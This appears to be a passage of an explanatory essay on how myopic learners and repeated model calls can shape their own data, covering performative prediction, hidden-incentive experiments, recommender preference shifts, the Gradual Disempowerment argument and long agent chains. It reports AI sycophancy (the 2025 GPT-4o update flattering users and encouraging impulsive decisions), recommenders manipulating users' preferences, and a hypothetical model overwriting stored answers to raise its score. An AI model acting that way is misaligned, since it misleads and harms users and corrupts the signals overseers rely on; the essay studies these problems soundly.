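*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people could lose control over their future through many sensible decisions to replace human work with AI, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

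The argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People can therefore influence institutions by voting, buying and refusing to cooperate. If AI systems become better and cheaper at most of these roles, each decision to replace people will make sense for whoever makes it, because a firm that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on human judgement may fall behind its rivals.

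As the replacements add up, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that can neglect their citizens because they live on oil revenue and don't need to tax them. They also expect the losses of influence to reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer employ many people can still lobby for laws that favour them, and a culture produced largely by machines may make this seem normal. By the time people want to reverse the process, they may no longer have enough influence to do so.

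The predicted loss would accumulate, like the track across the lawn. Bad results for people now change what institutions do partly through wages, votes and strikes, and the argument is that the replacements would weaken those links.

Farsighted investors would not necessarily prevent a loss of human influence. Expected resale prices make today's price reflect a distant event only if that event changes what the asset will pay its owner. Such a loss might leave dividends unchanged or even raise them, so investors might see no warning in an accurate price.

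Critics reply that people would still own the machines and could live off their shares in AI companies, as a retired couple with a large pension fund lives well without working. Kulveit and colleagues answer that ownership depends on enforcement by courts and governments, which would also rely less on human support. Pensioners today live among workers and voters who expect to retire one day and so have a reason to protect pensions. But legal systems can be durable, and their paper doesn't show that these systems would stop enforcing people's ownership.

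Another objection is that reliable AI advisers would warn their users and help them coordinate. Paul Christiano argued in 2019 that people with trustworthy AI systems could copy any strategy their competitors use to gain influence, and so roughly keep their own share of it. If this is right, competition alone need not disempower anyone. The reply is that a warning doesn't remove the incentive to automate. An honest adviser may tell a company's director that automation is bad for humanity if everyone does it, and also that her company will fail if she alone refuses. Copying a competitor's strategy doesn't help either if the strategy is to stop spending on people.

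This reply seems strong for a single firm and weaker for a large country, which can tax automation, pay its citizens an income or keep certain offices for humans. Whether countries would do so while competing with one another depends largely on treaties and enforcement. People have sometimes agreed to limit damaging competition, as they did with ozone-destroying chemicals, but they have often failed to. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a mechanism but offers no model for estimating how quickly it works or how much human participation is enough to stop it. The historical comparisons are suggestive at best, since even states that neglected their citizens still needed some people to run them.

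## Learners that change the data they later learn from

A forecast of a share price can move the price, and many other predictions also affect what they predict. If a navigation app sends everyone leaving a concert down the same side road, the road fills up and traffic slows. If a bank rates a borrower as risky and charges him more interest, he becomes more likely to default. The app and the bank later update their models on traffic and defaults that their own predictions helped to cause. Each update uses only data already collected, but a long series of updates can move the model and the people it describes far from where they began.

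Economists argued about this long before anyone trained such models. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 claim that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so defeat itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can allow for its own effect. Suppose a published poll shifts votes, but a small change in the published figure causes only a small change in the result. As the published figure rises from 0 to 100%, it must at some point equal the result it produces. Their proof shows that such a figure exists, but not whether a forecaster who keeps correcting the last forecast will ever reach it.

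### Refitting to a population that responds

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, answered that question for machine learning. Let θ stand for a model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the data that people generate while that model is in use. The *loss* measures error, for example as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Each retraining picks the numbers that would have worked best on the data from the last round:

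θ(k+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(k))

Suppose a food delivery company forecasts a district's daily orders, in thousands, and hires couriers to match. More couriers mean faster deliveries, which attract more customers, so a forecast of θ leads to average orders of 1 + 0.5θ. The company starts with a forecast of 0 and replaces it each month with the previous month's average, which is the forecast with the lowest squared error on that month's data. Its forecasts are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2.

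Nobody at the company aimed for 2,000 orders a day, and orders accumulated to that level without long-range steering. The company would make the same forecasts in the same order even if that volume were going to ruin the district's restaurants in five years.

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces yields the same model, as happens at θ = 2. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss once people had responded to its use. In the delivery example, the two coincide. If the variance of daily orders does not depend on the forecast, the average squared error is that variance plus (1 − 0.5θ)², which is also smallest at θ = 2.

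When a forecast changes how predictable the outcomes are, retraining can settle on a forecast that doesn't have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues use coins whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a numerical version, the forecaster gives one kind of coin a chance of 0.5 + θ of landing heads, while its true chance is 0.7 + 0.2θ. A second kind of coin is the mirror image. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the forecast and the true chance are both 75% and the average squared error is 0.1875. At θ = 1/3, the forecast is about 83% and the true chance is only about 77%, but the error falls to 0.1833. This forecast exaggerates the coins' bias, but it also makes them more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

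Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split such a change into two parts. On coins that behave as they do at the stable point, the exaggerated forecast raises the error by about 0.007. By changing the coins, it lowers the error by about 0.011. They call improvement on existing data "learning" and improvement through changed data "steering". (Their "steering" is broader than long-range steering, since it covers any gain from moving the population, however soon the gain arrives.)

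Retraining never finds the better forecast, because it compares all forecasts on the coins as they are now, and on those coins 83% scores worse than 75%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, since the data never contradict the model. Checking that a model is stable requires only the data it produces, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every other model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that this usually makes the optimal point much harder to find.

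### When retraining settles down

Retraining converges to a single stable point if people do not react too strongly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues make this precise with three numbers:

- ε is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in θ.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model change.
- κ is the least that the loss curves as θ changes. (The paper writes γ, which has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

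The condition is ε < κ/β. Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/κ. In the delivery example, ε is 0.5 and both β and κ are 2, so the distance must at least halve each month. It halves exactly, from 2 to 1, then to 0.5 and 0.25.

If average orders were 1 + 1.5θ, the forecasts would run 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing. If they were 1 − θ, the forecast would alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that weak influence alone does not guarantee that retraining converges. When the loss is linear in θ, each retraining moves θ to one end of its permitted range, and θ can keep switching between the two ends however little the population responds.

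Weak influence does limit how much a forecaster could gain by exploiting it. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, every stable point lies within 2Lε/κ of every optimal one. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) applies the same idea to companies. A firm that can hardly change its users can do no better than fit current data, while a firm with a lot of power over them can gain by pushing them towards more profitable behavior. In a simple model, this power is greatest for a monopoly and grows with the ability to personalize.

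The basic theory assumes that the population has no memory, so a given model always produces the same data, whatever models came before it. This limitation matters a great deal for long chains. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions in which past models have lasting effects on the population, which makes the population the persistent state. For example, a person who has watched conspiracy videos for a year will probably react to a new recommender differently from someone who has just opened an account.

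### Why ordinary training ignores its own influence

Demski's argument about a network that could make its next question easier explains why retraining passes over the 83% forecast. Suppose that the network's numbers θ determine its answer to a first question, and that this answer affects a second question, q. The total loss is L₁(θ) + L₂(θ, q(θ)), and a small change in θ changes it at the rate

∂L₁/∂θ + ∂L₂/∂θ + (∂L₂/∂q)·(dq/dθ).

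Ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, computes the first two terms. It treats the second question as fixed and omits the third term, the only one that reflects the manipulation. Suppose a slightly worse first answer raises the loss on the first question by 0.1 but makes the second question easier, lowering its loss by 1. Training counts only the 0.1 increase and corrects the first answer. Reinforcement learning with γ above 0 credits an action with later rewards, so it can learn to make such trade-offs.

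*Partial Agency* regards this omission as good. A predictor's job is to fit its beliefs to the world, and it fails at that job if it changes the world to match its beliefs, even if doing so improves its score.

One commenter suggested that the omission results from treating every example as an independent draw. Demski offered a counterexample in Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that doesn't assume independence and weights every computable hypothesis by how well it has predicted so far. Suppose the leading hypothesis makes less accurate predictions now in order to make later data easier to predict. A hypothesis with less weight can predict the later data just as well without having made the earlier errors, so it gains weight. Eventually the manipulative hypothesis has too little weight to affect the predictor's output, and the manipulation stops. This argument is convincing about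 the long run, but it leaves open how much manipulation might happen first.

Demski allows for exceptions besides the chance overlap in which one part of a network does both jobs. Training might produce an *inner optimizer*, a system that itself searches for actions that serve a goal. All corrections would then run through one coherent structure, and other parts of the network could not easily exploit a strategy they didn't understand. But an inner optimizer could still be short-sighted or have no opportunity to influence its data.

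Wei Dai raised a different problem in the comments. A capable model might improve its score on the present question by overwriting the correct answer stored in the computer's memory. Such a model would be completely myopic but would still change the world to fit its answers. Demski agreed that myopia is therefore a weaker condition than the one he wanted.

Another commenter thought that evolutionary algorithms would tend to produce far-sighted models, because a network that helps its own later performance is more likely to survive. Demski doubted that the effect would last, and the commenter later withdrew the argument. Experiments published the following year suggest that the argument had merit.

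### Two tests for hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learner starts to exploit its influence on its own data. The paper uses *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in a learner's later inputs caused by its own earlier outputs. Such a shift can be welcome. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent crashes, which changes its data. Problems arise when a learner could raise its score by causing a shift that its designers did not intend.

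They call this incentive *hidden* if the learner would not come to act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and practice, and *revealed* otherwise. To tell hidden incentives from revealed ones, they built two environments so simple that any learner to which the incentive was revealed should act on it.

The first is a prediction test in which the learner guesses two random numbers at each step. Both average 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But if the learner's guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 on the next step. If the numbers have a variance of 1, a guess just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error, on average, and reduces the next step's by 1. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts more error now to reduce error on the next step.

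The second is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. In the usual game, two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray. Here the agent's previous action takes the place of the other prisoner's choice:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

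Defecting always earns 1/2 more at the present step and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 per step, and an agent that always cooperates earns 0. An agent with a discount factor above 1/2 therefore does better by cooperating. With γ = 0, only the present reward counts, so a myopic learner should always defect. Defection is the desired behavior in this test because it shows that the learner is as myopic as its designers intended.

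Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. A simple model trained by small corrections gave predictions close to 0, and a standard reinforcement learner with γ = 0 learned to defect.

### An outer loop that can see further

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a widely used method for tuning learners automatically. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. A slower process like this, which acts on the results of many steps of a faster learner, is called an *outer loop*. The learners were still fully myopic and the rewards were unchanged, but many learners now failed both tests, especially when the population was large and T was small.

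In the dilemma, a learner that cooperates with probability p at every step earns (p − 1)/2 on average, so learners with a higher p tend to score better. But each learner's own updates lower p, because cooperating reduces the reward at the current step by 1/2. The outer loop compares whole learners and copies the cooperative ones. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner at the start, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it before its own updates turn it into a defector.

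Copying whole learners also removes the advantage of free riders in Demski's argument. The part of a network that takes a loss to make a question easier survives along with the part that benefits, much as a gene survives when the whole organism reproduces.

The team identified two mechanisms. The first is a longer selection window. If several steps pass between selections, a learner's score partly reflects how its earlier actions changed its situation. To isolate this mechanism, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the learner to maximize its total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

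But population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1 and only the present reward counted. This happened because a learner's present action is correlated with the state its previous action left it in. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it tends to be in the better row of the table, and the outer loop rewards it for being there.

In the paper's example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection, earns 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. On the next step, the copy earns 1/2 by defecting in an environment where its predecessor cooperated, but the original defector now faces its own earlier defection and earns −1/2. Once both defectors face their own earlier defection, they earn less than the three remaining cooperators, and selection starts to remove them.

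Correlation between successive actions can keep a myopic learner cooperating even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with γ = 0, which here keeps an average reward for each action, picks the action with the higher average, and tries a random action a tenth of the time. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2. But the agent mostly repeats its previous action, so defection usually follows defection and earns −1/2, while cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0. When defection's average becomes the higher one, the agent defects several times in a row, which lowers that average again. In 3 of 5 runs, the two averages stayed close together and the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The memoryless pricing programs that Banchio and Mantegazza studied kept prices high through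 a similar coupling.

The Q-learning result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, including those five, the agent mostly cooperated in only 10. It always learned to defect unless the researchers started it in the cooperative state and gave it an artificial first memory of being punished for defecting twice. When it did learn to cooperate, cooperation persisted after 50,000 steps.

These cases count as steering under the report's test, although over a very short horizon. Neither the outer loop nor the coupled averages would favor cooperation if it did not improve the next reward. An agent with a discount factor of zero can still respond to later consequences because something else in the process connects them to its actions.

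### Swapping the environments

If the link runs through a learner's own environment, moving the learner to another environment should break it. *Context swapping* trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates leaves a better situation behind, but a different learner benefits from it. If there are more copies than steps between selections by the outer loop, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

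In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary learners, and among the Q-learners it kept cooperation from ever becoming the main behavior. Swapping left the actions and rewards the same and changed only which learner received the later benefit, which is good evidence that this benefit had sustained the behavior. In effect, the method brings back Demski's free riders by giving each learner the rewards of another learner's sacrifice.

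It did not work perfectly. With only 10 learners and selection after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

It failed in a more realistic simulation of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step one reader arrived, and the recommender, which learned only to predict the next click, put the article it expected him to click at the top. His interest in that topic then rose, whether or not he clicked. Readers who liked the top article became more likely to return, which made other readers relatively rarer. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders at a time, both without population-based training and with it, in which case they selected for accuracy every ten steps.

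With selection, accuracy improved faster, but readers' interests drifted sooner and further, and the readership changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a typical site had only one type of reader left. The researchers built some of this drift into the environment, and it also occurred in the ordinary runs, so the outer loop does not explain all of it. But the outer loop appears to have added to the drift, because recommenders above about 60% accuracy caused larger shifts with selection than equally accurate ones did without it. Below that accuracy, selection was associated with smaller shifts. The pattern also depended on the readership changing faster than individual readers' interests.

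The basic drift is accumulation, and the extra drift under selection is probably steering. Context swapping made no significant difference to the drift. Its main effect was to slow learning when there was no outer loop. The researchers think the method is unsuitable here because the 20 sites become less alike, so what works on one may be wrong for another. This is a serious limitation, since real groups of users also differ and change over time.

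### Recommenders in use

Real recommenders are increasingly built to optimize over longer periods than the simulated one. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), recommenders traditionally tried to satisfy users' current desires, but a growing number use reinforcement learning to increase long-term engagement. Standard engagement measures don't account for whether users' preferences have changed, so these recommenders can score well by changing their users' preferences to make them easier to engage.

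Keeping the recommender myopic removes that reason to change users, but it doesn't prevent the change. Krueger and colleagues note that hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behavior, which can still happen incidentally. If somebody clicks on a video about knife sharpening, a next-click recommender shows her another one. If each video makes her slightly keener on knives, her interest may grow considerably over several months. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) considers shorter horizons as a remedy but favors the earlier-named paper's approach of estimating, before release, how a recommender would change its users and penalizing unwanted changes. That approach requires somebody to decide which changes are unwanted.

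Whether recommenders shift people's preferences much in practice is disputed, and political content has received most of the attention. Manoel Ribeiro, who co-authored a study of YouTube, said that someone who followed the site's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than usual (quoted in Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). This suggests that users' own choices account for much of what they watch, but those choices might be partly the result of earlier recommendations.

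*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a site that imitated YouTube, and some received more partisan recommendations than others. The team found no detectable polarizing effect on attitudes. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The result is strong evidence against a large and rapid effect, but it can't exclude a small effect that builds up over thousands of sessions, the kind expected from a chain of next-click recommendations.

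Other experiments did find effects, but they changed or measured different things. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines a model with two controlled experiments. It reports that a ranking that both rewards engagement and adapts to each user increases how much ideologically extreme content people consume and polarizes audiences. People may read more extreme articles without changing their opinions, so this finding is compatible with the null result on attitudes.

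In another 2025 experiment, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile political content people saw in their X feeds, and this changed how they felt about the other party. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thought the result helps reconcile the conflicting evidence, arguing that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, whereas changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. The expert also warned that the study measured short-term effects at the height of the 2024 American election campaign, among people whose feeds already contained a lot of politics.

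The largest recent test is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment with 9,386 social media users that also took place around that election. It compared five alternative ways of ranking posts, four of which aimed to reduce polarization, and tracked users' behavior on the platforms and their answers to repeated surveys. The paper presents the rankings as a way to reduce polarization without sacrificing engagement. If that holds up, the order of a feed affects attitudes, and companies have some freedom to choose a less divisive order with little loss of engagement.

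Users may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) presents a mathematical model of people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their opinions. In the model, when everyone else follows recommendations passively, a person who adjusts how often she ignores them can limit the drift in her opinions better than one who ignores them at a fixed rate. This result has not yet been tested in the field.

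Together, the experiments make it plausible that short-sighted recommendations gradually change some users, mainly in what they watch and how they feel about opponents. That gradual change would be accumulation. The experiments give much weaker support to steering, the idea that recommenders change users *because* changed users click more. Testing for steering would require comparing recommenders that differ only in the length of the period of user behavior used to train or select them, and none of these experiments did so. Steering could arise even at a company that trains only on the next click, if the company tries out new versions for several weeks and keeps those with the most active users. Those trials are an outer loop with a much longer window than the training.

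### Thumbs up for flattery

A well-documented failure from 2025 involved both a short-term training signal and a trial of this kind. On 24 April, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was conspicuously *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

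In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the problem arose because it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of the chatbot evolves. According to its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Along with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked useful separately, had probably combined to cause the problem. The chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes made it worse, though there was no evidence that it did so in general.

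Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the favorable numbers. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside commentary, argues that ratings and user trials of this type inherently reward sycophancy. The trial failed as a safeguard because, like the training signal, it measured whether people liked the answers and not how a month of being agreed with affected them.

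Agreeable answers earn better ratings immediately, so training could favor them without any change in the users. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model learned to make users dependent so that they would rate it more highly later. Any lasting harm to users would be a side effect that the ratings didn't measure, and a chain of such conversations would be a case of accumulation. Restoring the old version, however, was steering, because people at OpenAI saw what the update was doing and changed the model for that reason. They needed only a few days because the effects were so obvious. A slower change in users might not have prompted anyone to act.

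OpenAI said that it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This addresses the immediate problem, since flattery that pleases a user today may disappoint her by next month. But it also extends the period that the training signal covers, and in Krueger and colleagues' experiments a longer period gave learners an incentive to influence their own data. A model rewarded for satisfaction over several months could score well by giving better advice or by making its users easier to satisfy, and developers could not tell which from the ratings alone.

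Sycophancy has remained a problem for other developers too. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted figures from Anthropic's study of how people ask its model Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. The figures measure how often the behavior occurs, not how much of it comes from short-term feedback.

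## Repeated calls to a model that handles one step

A language model that answers one prompt at a time can work on a project for weeks if a program keeps calling it. Each call reads some text, writes some text and stops, and the next call may start with no memory of it. Programmers have built large pieces of software this way. Whether many short-sighted steps are enough to carry out a long plan depends on how short-sighted each call is and on who did the planning.

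### How far ahead one call looks

Next-token training partly tunes a model's computation at earlier tokens to help with later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much this matters. They considered two reasons why the computation at one token might help with later ones. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something useless for the present token because it will be useful later. With *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the present token, and this happens to help later as well. To separate the two, they trained some models "myopically", so that errors on later tokens did not adjust the computation at earlier ones. The *myopia gap*, or how much worse these models perform than ordinary ones, measures the value of pre-caching.

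The first experiment used a task that rewards computing values before they are needed. The model reads a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one, but occasionally it must apply a complicated function to each of the last ten numbers and add up the results. Applying the function to each number as it arrives doesn't help with that number's own answer, but it leaves only an addition for later. Small models with ordinary training learned to do this, even when the sum was required only 1% of the time and about 90% of the prepared values were never useful. The myopically trained models did little or no better than a program that always answers zero.

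On ordinary text the gap was small. GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier words reached 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of using them. The gap grew with model size, and at 2.8 billion parameters Wu and colleagues no longer considered it negligible. Because these models are tiny by present standards and the training texts were only 64 tokens long, the trend is more relevant to current models than the exact figures are.

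How far a model looks ahead also depends on what it has learned to do. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimates how much information a model's computation carries about later tokens before the model writes the next one. This information faded within a few tokens on text generated from a simple grammar. It stayed high for much longer on a path-finding task, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

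Also in 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, its activity already represented "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted one for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". Within a single call, a model can therefore choose words to fit an ending it has not yet reached, but this doesn't show whether it gives any weight to what happens after its answer.

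Developers now also train their leading models with reinforcement learning on long tasks, where the reward often arrives only at the end. Such a model may have learned to leave a note in one call because doing so helped twenty calls later. Its success on a long project is therefore not evidence that myopic steps would have been enough.

### What the loop keeps

A *scaffold* is the program that turns single calls into a continuing process. It builds a prompt from stored text, calls the model, runs any commands in the output, stores the results and calls the model again. In the notation used earlier, with M for the model,

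a(t) = M(prompt built from x(t))

and x(t+1) is whatever the files, programs and notes look like after the scaffold has carried out a(t). If each call starts afresh, the stored text in x(t) is its only connection to earlier calls.

Suppose a company has a model translate a 400-page repair manual one page per call. Without stored text, the same valve might have three different names by page 50. If each call can add its choices to a glossary that later calls read, the valve keeps one name throughout, although no call has seen more than a page of the manual. Other parts of a plan can be stored in the same way:

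| Part of the plan | Where it can be stored | What a later call gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | An instruction file that every call reads | What the finished work should do |
| The order of work | A task list | What to do next |
| The division of work | A file marking a task as taken | What to leave to other agents |
| Past decisions | The code's history of changes | What changed, and why |
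| Failed attempts | Working notes | What not to try again |
| The standard of success | Automatic tests | Whether the last change helped |

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, documented a large project of this kind in February 2026. He set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work in parallel on a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Whenever a session ended, a simple loop started a new one with no memory of the last. No agent was in charge of the others. Each claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder, did the work, and merged it into the common code.

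After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the project had cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of code, or roughly 50 lines and $10 per session. The compiler could build the Linux kernel for three processor families. It still used one component of an existing compiler, GCC, to start Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slowly. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones.

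Carlini wrote almost none of the compiler, but he chose the goal, built the loop and spent much of his effort on the tests. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux build, he changed the tests so that GCC compiled most of the files and each agent could look for faults in a different subset of the remaining files. Carlini therefore did much of the long-range steering, since the goal of compiling Linux affected individual sessions largely through tests he had chosen for that purpose.

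Stored text can also lead a group of agents to outcomes nobody planned. In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Each agent had a record of events, a diary, and notes on its relationships with the others, all stored outside the model. The towns had the same roles and rules but different models, and their outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the loss of the whole population. Agents also behaved differently when they shared a town with agents based on other companies' models. Each town ran only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But the result supports the company's recommendation to test the whole deployed system, because a test of single calls would leave out the diaries and the other agents.

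### How long a chain lasts before it fails

If each step is right with probability p, if steps succeed or fail independently, and if one mistake ruins the task, then the chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps that the system completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If steps fail independently, a chain has a 50% chance of finishing without an error at about 69 steps when each step is 99% reliable, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the chain about ten times as long. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it could let a system finish a full working week's work instead of an afternoon's.

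Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, started from this formula and then tested its assumptions. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The researchers supplied the plan and all the information, so the models only had to look up each number and add it. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had made an error in more than half of the tasks by the fifteenth step. By the formula, that corresponds to a reliability of at most about 95.5% per step, well below the model's accuracy at the start.

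The models got worse as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of previous answers and varied how many of them were wrong. Accuracy at step 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free record, made more mistakes when the record contained mistakes. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may treat a series of errors as a pattern to continue.

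Models trained to reason before they answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their training may have favored success over likely continuations, or the scaffold may have protected them by removing their earlier reasoning. Deleting the old record also helped the other models. In the longest runs, where models had to process many words in a single answer, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. Both models are now old, and the task gave them no opportunity to notice and correct mistakes, although most long projects depend on doing so.

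Toby Ord proposed a version of the formula based on working time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. Ord applied this to data from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that an agent completes half the time. It doesn't measure how far ahead the agent looks or how much it values later results.

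If the risk of failure is constant, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) as long as those it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long, which means that agents failed at short tasks more often than a constant risk would predict.

A common extension of the model sets the success rate to exp(−(t/s)^κ), where t is the length of the task, s is a scale parameter, and κ below 1 means the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. METR's ratios correspond to a κ between about 0.63 and 0.82. Hamilton's analysis, reviewed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), put κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord then withdrew the half-life hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded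 that an agent's risk of failure falls during a task.

Zhao shows that the data do not establish this either. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% risk of failure every ten minutes, and half are hard, with a 50% risk. The average success rate is 74.5% for ten-minute tasks, 61.5% for twenty-minute tasks and 54.8% for thirty-minute tasks. The risk within each task is constant, but the apparent risk falls from 25.5% in the first ten minutes to 17.4% in the second and 11.0% in the third, because more of the successes come from easy tasks as tasks get longer.

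Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, two successful attempts at a ten-minute task are as likely as one success at a twenty-minute task, since both require getting through twenty minutes of work without failing. If two successes are more likely than that, risk probably rises within tasks. Zhao found this pattern for five leading models in an earlier version of METR's data. In a later version, the result depends on how METR estimated human working times. The method also assumes that a long task is like a longer version of a short one, which the data cannot confirm. The pattern could instead arise because human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent. For now, controlled experiments like the running totals are better evidence about what happens late in a chain, though they cover much simpler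 work.

### A million steps without an error

A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed a million steps without an error using a small, cheap model, by checking every step before taking the next.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received the current position, the previous move and a general strategy, and returned the next move and the position it would produce. The scaffold repeated each call until one answer had three more votes than any other, then passed the position from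 that answer to the next call.

If the model's errors are independent and there is only one wrong answer to compete with the right one, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

At p = 0.999 and k = 3, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so the whole solution has about a 99.9% chance of being free of errors. The lead needed for a given overall reliability grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

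Errors were not entirely independent. Some positions were much harder for the model than others, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The team therefore discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, since both tended to mean the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This barely changed the average error rate but reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong.

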